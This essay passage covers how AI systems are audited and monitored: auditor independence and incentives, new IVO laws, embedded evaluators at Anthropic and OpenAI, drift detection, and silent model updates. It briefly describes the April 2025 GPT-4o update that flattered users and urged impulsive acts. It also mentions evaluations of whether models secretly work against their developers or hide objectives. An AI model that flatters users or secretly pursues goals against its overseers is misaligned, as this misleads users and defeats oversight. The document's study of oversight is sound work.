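*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law lets auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also identify problems with the law's metrics, the groups it covers and the reliability of the data. They work for a company that sells software for these audits, so their criticism does not come from opposing audits in general.

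The city did little to make up for these gaps. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the responsible city department had enforced the law over two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints to find offenders, but when the staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

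The law made audits compulsory but left out several of the steps that make them informative. Employers decide which of their tools the law covers, no result counts as a failure, and no one has to find a remedy or re-test after a low ratio. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits in a standard format, with version numbers. The city could also require employers to register every hiring tool they use and explain why they consider any of them exempt. It would then know which employers to ask about a missing audit.

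### One version, one use, one date

Even a thorough audit supports only a limited conclusion. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A reader who remembers this as "auditors found the system safe" has dropped the method, the period and the type of risk. Financial auditors call this problem the expectations gap. The public thinks an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, but auditors promise much less.

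Gerchick and colleagues often could not interpret a change in a tool's ratios between 2023 and 2024 because, without version numbers, they could not tell whether the vendor had altered the tool. How an employer uses the tool also matters, because two employers can set different cut-off scores on the same software and reject very different people.

Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. NTIA, a US government agency, cites a similar concern in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), that audits before release may not capture how a system behaves once people use it in a particular setting.

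The findings in an audit report can go out of date at different times. If the tax company installs a new model in October, the auditors' finding about accuracy no longer covers the advice the piano teacher gets in November. Their finding that an adviser signs every draft may still hold, because it concerns the company's procedures, which the update did not change.

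## Who pays the auditor and who checks the auditor

Employers in New York choose and pay their own bias auditors, and some have reportedly paid for an audit and then kept the results private. Auditors in many other fields also rely on the organisations they examine for their income. Economists have studied how this affects what auditors report, and a large experiment in India tested an alternative.

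### Why sellers buy certificates

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explained what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Suppose half of the tax systems on sale are careful and worth $1,000 a year to a client, and half are careless and worth $200. A careful system costs its developer $700 a year per client, and a careless one costs $100. A client who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $600. Careful developers lose money at that price, so they leave the market. Clients then realise that only careless systems remain, and the price falls to $200 or less.

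A certifier who can tell the systems apart solves the problem. A careful developer could charge up to $1,000 with a certificate, so it would gain from buying one if it cost less than $300 per client.

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that the AI market has this problem. In a survey they cite of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. A careful company could publish its system's weaknesses to show that it has nothing to hide, but competitors and people who want to sue it could also use this information.

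A certifier that sellers pay may have little reason to tell buyers much. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) analyses a monopoly certifier that chooses both its fee and how much to disclose. Suppose three developers sell systems worth $200, $600 and $1,000. Buyers assume that any system without a certificate is the least valuable one, so they pay only $200 for it.

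| What the certifier publishes | Fee | Who pays it | Certifier's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each system's exact value | Just under $800 | The best developer | About $800 |
| Each system's exact value | Just under $400 | The two better developers | About $800 |
| Only that it has tested the system | Just under $400 | All three | About $1,200 |

In the last case, buyers pay the average value, $600, for every certified system. Even the worst developer gains slightly by paying the fee, since it would otherwise get $200. The certifier earns the most by telling buyers nothing about how the three systems differ. In Lizzeri's model, the certifier would refuse a certificate only to systems worth less than nothing.

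Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to disclose everything. But he assumes that certifiers always follow the disclosure rule they announce. Real auditors may bend their rules to keep a client.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits the plant three times, measures pollutants in its wastewater and boiler exhaust, and reports to the state regulator.

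Under the existing rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, less than it would have cost to take all the measurements at most of them, so some auditors were presumably making up numbers.

The experiment covered 473 plants. About half stayed under the old rules, and the researchers changed four things for the rest:

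1. **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
3. **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. These colleges were not allowed to audit this class of plant themselves.
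4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

If each reading has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has about an 11% chance of having none of those checked.

To find out how honest the audits were under the old rules, the researchers also back-checked some comparison plants without warning their auditors. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked suspicious.

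Under the new rules, false reports of compliance were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement probably came from the incentives and not from a better selection of auditors.

A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The reductions were concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

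Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Back-checks alone would do little if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor, and auditors might take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked it. The experiment lasted only two years and covered one kind of regulation in one state, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other fields.

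### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis worked under the opposite arrangement. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate how safe they were. *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, by the policy analyst Keller Scholl, describes how a bank that could not get the top rating from one agency would go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies competed with each other and had government approval, but an agency that refused to give the top rating lost business at once, while any penalty for an inaccurate rating was years away.

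Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that also suggest commercial pressure affected ratings. At one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that assigned them, and the gap between the two teams' ratings predicted later downgrades. The other study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. These studies are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, but their findings are consistent with the results from Gujarat.

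### New laws on AI auditors

Several American laws and bills now use the idea of an independent verification organisation (IVO), a body that a government recognises as qualified to assess AI systems independently of their developers. The table draws on *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a survey of these measures by Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), and on a legal summary of the California laws published by Mondaq.

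| Measure | Who must have an audit | Who approves the auditors | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law) | Nobody | The state's Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | Criteria due by 1 May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 (law) | Nobody, but auditors must register | The same agency keeps the register | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Large frontier developers, every year, for catastrophic risks | No named body; auditors must be competent and financially independent | 2028 |
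| Connecticut HB 5222 (law) | Nobody; a pilot with up to five IVOs | Department of Consumer Protection | Passed in May 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (federal discussion draft) | Developers of frontier models, twice a year | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body | Not law; released in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill) | Very large frontier developers, every six months | Department of Commerce | Not law; introduced in July 2026 |

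Of the four state laws, only Illinois's makes audits compulsory. California and Connecticut offer companies some help in court. Under SB 813, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit over harm from an AI model but does not decide the outcome. The federal draft would protect the IVOs themselves from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That protection might attract more IVOs, but it would also remove one reason for them to be careful.

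AB 1405 applies to audits that check compliance with state law. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work, or assign anyone who worked for the client in the past 12 months and was responsible there for the subject of the audit. As Mondaq describes the law, the company can still choose and pay its auditor, as plants in Gujarat could under the old rules. After signing both laws, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for expert recommendations by 16 November on whether IVOs should work inside frontier companies.

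Kalkar and colleagues criticise most of these measures for focusing on frontier developers and catastrophic risks. For example, none of the compulsory audits in the table would cover the piano teacher's tax system, even if it gave thousands of people bad advice.

### The argument over a market for verification

Many of these measures draw on two similar proposals, one by Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom and the other by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic. As Scholl summarises them, the government would set standards for outcomes and license private independent verification organisations (IVOs). Developers could opt in, and those certified by an IVO would get partial protection from liability. IVOs that failed to ensure that developers met the standards could lose their licences.

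Supporters expect IVOs to compete to develop better ways of measuring safety. Freedman also hopes the arrangement would "insulate the facts" about an AI system from political decisions about what to do with it.

Scholl doubts both claims. He points out that vaccines are safe but have still become a political issue. He also expects developers to want a certificate quickly and cheaply, so an IVO that did more than the government's minimum would lose clients. Buyers might not object, because much of the harm from an unsafe system could fall on other people. He doesn't think penalties after the event would deter IVOs much either. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, were fined only $745,000. Hadfield and Clark's version, unlike Fathom's, does allow an IVO to penalise a developer without giving up its income from that client.

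Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* recognises that payment by clients is a problem and calls for independence rules, accreditation of evaluators and clearer liability. It quotes Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, who thinks a "pay-for-play business" will always look less than impartial and wants accreditors to oversee it. But the credit-rating agencies had official approval too, so accreditation would have to check the quality of an evaluator's work as well as its qualifications.

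Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient IVO. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. The Gujarat experiment suggests a partial answer, because auditors there could not compete for plants but could earn up to 50% more by being accurate. But they used an established method of measuring pollution. AI evaluators still have to invent many of their methods, and it is harder to reward them for improving those methods when nobody yet knows the right answer.

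### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Both companies later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

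Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive internal access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR's six evaluators have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data or confidential exchanges with lawyers, and they need special approval to see a model's design. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

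OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
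- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

thezvi welcomes these projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read internal Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety policies. OpenAI says that the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord. That may be true, since the Accord does not appear to require employee-like access.

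OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September, before Apollo signed the agreement, that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on companies' decisions.

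### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the company had been looking for the source of a September article about the design of GPT-6 Astra and suspected them of giving details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher.

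Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says that security staff examined the researchers' personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear. OpenAI told the Journal that the three had violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI has also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but has not published the details.

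The researchers deny responsibility for the leak. They say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had supposedly mishandled. Before their dismissal, they had called for more cooperation on safety across the industry and warned colleagues about new designs that could make models harder to understand or control. In an open letter, they wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". Wang worries that employees will now be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on.

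Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts without the details of the investigation. Companies have good reasons to punish leaks of trade secrets, even to safety researchers. But employees who are unsure which conversations could get them fired will probably tell auditors less. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic reduces this uncertainty by telling staff to share information except in listed categories.

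### A fund that pays the auditors

Changing who pays evaluators would not remove their dependence on companies for access, so even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer could feel pressure from it. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they need to be careful if they want companies to give them access again.

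Kalkar and colleagues propose a system that addresses both money and access:

1. A law requires AI companies to pay fees into a common fund, on a sliding scale that reflects how much evaluation their systems are likely to need.
2. An oversight body decides which IVOs are qualified, and for what kind of work.
3. Qualified IVOs bid for each evaluation by submitting a plan. A separately governed fund administrator appoints a committee to oversee the choice, and compares prices only among bids that are technically good enough.
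4. The company can object to an IVO that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but cannot choose a different one itself.
5. The fund pays the IVO for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever it finds.
6. If the company refuses to hand over information, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision. The IVO can also report that it did not have enough evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company cannot pass by withholding records.

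Parts of this already exist elsewhere. Publicly traded American companies must pay fees that fund the body overseeing their auditors, and drug companies pay fees towards the FDA's review of their products. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment. Some of Kalkar's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they could gain from a compulsory market, but their design also limits what evaluators could do to please clients.

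| | Gujarat experiment | Kalkar and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random | Committee chooses among bids, or rotates qualified IVOs |
| Fee | Flat rate from a central fund | Price in the winning bid, from a compulsory fund |
| Repeat measurements | Random 20% of readings | Reviews of selected evaluations, with money reserved for repeating tests |
| Reward for accuracy | Higher pay in the second year | Better chance of future work |
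| Consequences for the company | Regulator could fine or close a plant | Regulators, courts and buyers decide |

The proposal keeps the features of the Gujarat system that stop companies from rewarding lenient auditors. A committee can also choose an IVO with the right expertise for the system being audited, which a random draw might not do, although companies might try to influence the committee. With only a few frontier developers and few qualified evaluators, the same developers and evaluators would often be paired again under either method.

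The proposal is weaker on back-checks. The oversight body would review some evaluations at random, but Kalkar and colleagues do not set a minimum share, and tests would be repeated only when there was a documented reason. For many expert systems, it would be feasible to repeat tests routinely. If the tax company's auditors had concealed all 12 files with foreign income, a second team that re-examined a random 80 of the 400 files would have had about a 93% chance of finding at least one.

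Repeating a test is less useful when nobody knows whether the test works. Two teams could both miss a hidden objective in a model because they used the same inadequate method. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want separate institutions to establish what each method can detect, and IVOs to say when no reliable method exists.

Honest reports may also have little effect if nobody acts on them. Plants in Gujarat faced a regulator that could shut them down, and those with the most to fear cut their pollution the most. A pooled fund could produce equally honest reports about AI systems without making the systems safer, unless regulators or buyers responded to bad results.

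### Checking the auditors

Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends that the bodies overseeing AI auditors keep public registers, investigate complaints, arrange peer review and publish disciplinary results. A register alone proves little about the auditors listed on it. California's, for example, will include each auditor's own description of its services and procedures, although the state can remove an auditor after a confirmed violation.

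Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body inspect a mixture of random, high-stakes and disputed evaluations. An IVO whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. An IVO that failed seriously or repeatedly would get no new work and could lose its status. They also suggest adding simulated cases with known answers to evaluators' ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do. This shows whether evaluators find known faults when they do not know they are being tested.

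Checking auditors requires people who know enough to recognise a bad evaluation and have no stake in the result. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges had experience measuring pollution and could not compete for the audits they checked. In AI, the few people with comparable expertise often know one another, have worked for the same companies and hold similar views about which risks matter. California's 12-month rule keeps some former employees off an audit, but a reviewer who left a developer two years ago may still share its assumptions about what to test.

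## Monitoring for drift after approval

Monitoring covers the time between one examination or audit and the next. The tax company's auditors came once, in the autumn. By June, the share of drafts that advisers had to correct had already tripled, which was visible only in the count of corrections. Monitoring also gives a licensing body evidence for renewing, restricting or withdrawing a licence.

### Three kinds of drift

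A system's performance can change because its inputs change, because the correct answers change, or because the model itself changes. To find out which has happened, engineers can keep a set of old cases with known answers and rerun the system on them.

| What changes | Example | Result of rerunning the old cases |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A tax system tested on piano teachers and plumbers starts to receive couriers who earn through three delivery apps | Same answers, still correct |
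| The relation between inputs and correct answers | The legislature changes the allowance for working at home, so the same room and rent now give a different deduction | Same answers, some now wrong |
| The model | The developer installs an update | Different answers |

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so engineers have to run each old case several times before concluding that the model has changed.

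Several kinds of drift can occur at once. Covid-19 changed both who came to hospital and what a fever was likely to mean. *From Algorithm to Bedside* notes that clinical models built before the pandemic performed unpredictably during it.

### A model that had not drifted

A system may perform poorly after launch because it never worked well at that site, not because it drifted. A well-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

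In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 stays at their own hospital. Its discrimination score was 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that scores in outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

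A chart comparing the model's performance at Michigan each month with the month before could have shown a steady line, because the model had never performed well there. Monitoring for drift therefore has to start from a local test that shows the system works.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They suggest that the first version performed poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert based on the order may come too late to help.

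The second version beat the first at every site, with discrimination scores of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. But the sites differed considerably:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination score | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
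| Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, even though both hospitals use the same product. The model did better where more sepsis began in the emergency department, probably because sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to predict. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases had no usable score because they began within the first hour and before a blood count was available.

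The new version still raises many false alarms. Staff would deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The study did not measure whether the model saves lives. By August 2025, Epic said that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### How a cumulative-sum chart works

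Once a local test has established a normal error rate, someone has to decide whether a later rise in errors is more than chance. A single bad week is weak evidence, so a cumulative-sum chart, which factories have used since the 1950s, adds up the errors above the normal rate over several weeks.

Suppose reviewers check 200 randomly chosen cases a week. The tax system normally gets 4% of its cases wrong, so they find 8 errors in an average week. The company wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 8%, or 16 errors a week. It sets up the chart as follows:

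1. Choose a reference value halfway between the two, here 12.
2. Each week, subtract 12 from the number of errors and add the result to last week's total, S.
3. If the new total is negative, set it to 0. Otherwise a long run of good weeks would build up a credit, and a later rise in errors would have to use it up before anyone noticed.
4. Raise an alarm when S goes above a threshold, here 10.

The formula is:

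S = max(0, previous S + errors − 12)

If the error rate doubles after week two and each week brings exactly the expected number of errors, the chart develops like this:

| Week | Errors | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 + 8 − 12 = −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 + 8 − 12 = −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 0 + 16 − 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 + 16 − 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 + 16 − 12 | 12: alarm |

The alarm comes in the third week after the change. Real counts vary by chance, so it may come sooner or later. If errors are independent of one another, the binomial distribution gives the average waiting times for different thresholds:

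| Alarm when S is above | Average time to notice a rise to 8% | Average time between false alarms at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 weeks | Several centuries |
| 3 | 1.7 weeks | About 28 months |
| 0 | 1.2 weeks | About 17 weeks |

A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. Suppose the company handles 5,000 cases a week, so that a rise in the error rate from 4% to 8% means 200 extra wrong answers a week. Lowering the threshold from 10 to 3 would prevent about 340 of them each time the rate doubled, but would cause a false alarm about every 28 months. That seems worthwhile. Lowering it further to 0 would prevent only about 100 more and cause three false alarms a year, and staff who often investigate for nothing may stop taking alarms seriously.

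Errors in expert work are often not independent. A system that misreads one rule will be wrong about every client in the same trade, and a week with many such clients could set off a false alarm. The chart is also slow to detect changes smaller than the one it was designed for. If the error rate rises to only 6%, reviewers find 12 errors in an average week, S does not tend to grow, and an alarm at a threshold of 10 takes about 20 weeks on average. A company that wants to detect such a rise sooner should use a reference value of 10 instead of 12.

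A single chart can also hide a problem that affects only some clients, as the tax company's monthly count did with foreign income. Separate charts for each type of client would help, but they need more reviews. Twenty charts like the one above, each with a threshold of 3, would together produce a false alarm about every six weeks.

### Why the errors are hard to count

The calculation assumes that reviewers know which answers are wrong. In many fields, nobody finds out for years, if ever. The tax authority may examine a return two years later, and it never examines most of them. The company therefore has to rely on its reviewers, whose performance can also drift. If the system's error rate doubles from 4% to 8% while tired reviewers go from noticing every error to noticing half, they still report 8 errors a week and the chart stays flat. Planting known errors in some drafts would show that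 reviewers were missing them.

In medicine, people also act on a system's warnings, which changes the outcomes used to check them. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls such actions confounding medical interventions. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would get seriously ill without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 illnesses. In the records, only 10 of the 100 warnings look correct. Effective treatment therefore makes the model look less accurate, and a developer who retrained it on these records would be training it to classify the 30 patients as safe.

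Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which makes it more likely that the patient will count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model came into use, so this bias was probably small in their study.

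One solution is to run a model silently, so that nobody sees its predictions. The hospitals did this with the first version after the second replaced it, but they could not run both versions silently because staff depended on the alerts. Ansari and colleagues instead use causal inference, a set of statistical methods for estimating what would have happened without the intervention. The accuracy of these estimates depends on their assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

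Reviewing also costs money. If an adviser can mark 20 drafts a day, reviewing 200 a week takes two full-time advisers. With only 50 reviews a week, the company would need four weeks to collect 200 cases, and the chart with a threshold of 10 would take about 14 weeks to detect a doubling of the error rate. At 5,000 cases a week, about 2,700 extra wrong answers would go out before the chart detected the change, compared with about 680 with 200 reviews a week. Small users have even less data. By the 3/n rule, a clinic that checks 20 cases and finds no errors can rule out only error rates above about 15%.

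Cheaper forms of monitoring do not require knowing the correct answers. A company can track the mix of clients, for instance, or the share of cases that the system refers to a person. This can reveal a change in the inputs within days, but it would miss the new home-working allowance, because the clients and the system's answers would look the same as before.

A company can decide in advance which monitoring results will make it act. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, gives the example of a model that staff review every quarter and must validate again if its discrimination score falls below 0.72 or the prevalence of the condition it predicts changes by more than 10%. A rule like this prevents arguments about whether a decline is serious, although a quarterly review could leave a fault unnoticed for three months.

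### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change to a model can affect far more people far faster than a change in the law or in a clinic's patients. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it became noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

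OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the update's release, automated tests gave good results and a small group of trial users liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

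By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the update, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when other figures look good.

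Monitoring worked quickly here, but the fault was unusually easy to spot because many people use ChatGPT and can recognise flattery without training. If an update had made the model slightly worse at answering questions about withholding tax, few users would have noticed. The episode also shows the risk of using customer satisfaction as a measure of quality. User approval ratings might have made the new version look like an improvement, since the people who tried it before release liked it.

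OpenAI expected the effects to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance, and it admits that it gave too little information about the changes in its release notes. A company with a product built on the same model might have tested it in March and had no clear sign in late April that the results were out of date.

### Checking which model is in use

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users without public disclosure. A developer can make such a change without touching the model's parameters, for example by rewriting the standing instructions, adjusting a safety filter or sending some questions to a cheaper model. The researchers examined nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) to find out whether an outsider could confirm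 that the model in a published safety evaluation is the one customers receive.

| What the company provides | Companies (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered model names | 9 |
| Safety results with figures | 7 |
| A central list showing which exact version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Evaluations that name the exact version tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that the tested version is the one in use | 0 |
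| Terms of service that allow outside benchmarking | 3 |

OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives detailed safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the report does not specify which of these OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest to linking its results to the released model, stating that it had evaluated the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its results on dangerous capabilities were the highest scores from several internal versions. Customers also have only the company's word that the name they request leads to the model it tested.

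General names are even less reliable. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. A hospital that had approved "deepseek-chat" at the beginning would have been using a different model by the end without changing its own software. The same name can also refer to different products from different sellers. Microsoft, for example, offers OpenAI's models with a default content filter that OpenAI's own service does not have.

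The study measures what companies disclose, and does not show that any of them secretly replaced a model. One researcher did all the scoring, although a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. The zero in the table is probably sound, because the researchers searched for counterexamples. The count of companies that allow benchmarking is more debatable. Of the nine companies, only Cohere explicitly bans it, while five others have broader clauses against using the service to compete, which might apply to an independent tester.

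Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a hash. This is a code calculated from the version's contents, and it changes if any part of them changes. An evaluator can record the hash and later request exactly that version, but still has to trust Replicate to run it.

Abraham and Bucknall propose that regulators replace vague terms like "material change" with three triggers:

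- A marked change in capabilities, or in how often the model refuses requests, would require a full re-evaluation.
- A measurable shift in answers to a fixed set of prompts would require the company to update its documentation.
- Any change to instructions, filters, routing or other components would require a public log entry within a set period.

The researchers give only illustrative thresholds, and admit that companies might keep a model stable on the fixed prompts while it changed elsewhere. Giving qualified outsiders secret prompts would make that harder. The researchers also want legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith.

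A company that builds on someone else's model can partly protect itself from drift. It can request the model by a dated version instead of a general name, and rerun its old cases every night. If the answers change, it can stop sending drafts to clients until someone has looked into it.

### Change plans for medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices cannot legally make every update they like. In the United States, a significant change to an approved device can require a new application to the FDA, which discourages silent updates but also delays improvements. The predetermined change control plan is a compromise. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should contain three parts:

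1. a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
2. the methods by which it will develop, validate and introduce them
3. an assessment of their likely effects

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device application. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again. For a sepsis model, the plan might allow yearly retraining on a hospital's recent patients if the new version matches the old one on a set of cases the manufacturer did not use for training. Switching to a different kind of model would still need a new application.

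Few manufacturers have used the option so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 16.7% of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or about 28, had such a plan. The plans also cover only changes the manufacturer intends. They do not show when a hospital's patients have changed, and a manufacturer can hardly describe in advance how a supplier will change an underlying language model.

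The FDA has not yet decided what monitoring to require for those cases. In *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), the agency acknowledged that manufacturers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked what monitoring methods are already in use and what should trigger a closer look, but stressed that it was not proposing any policy.

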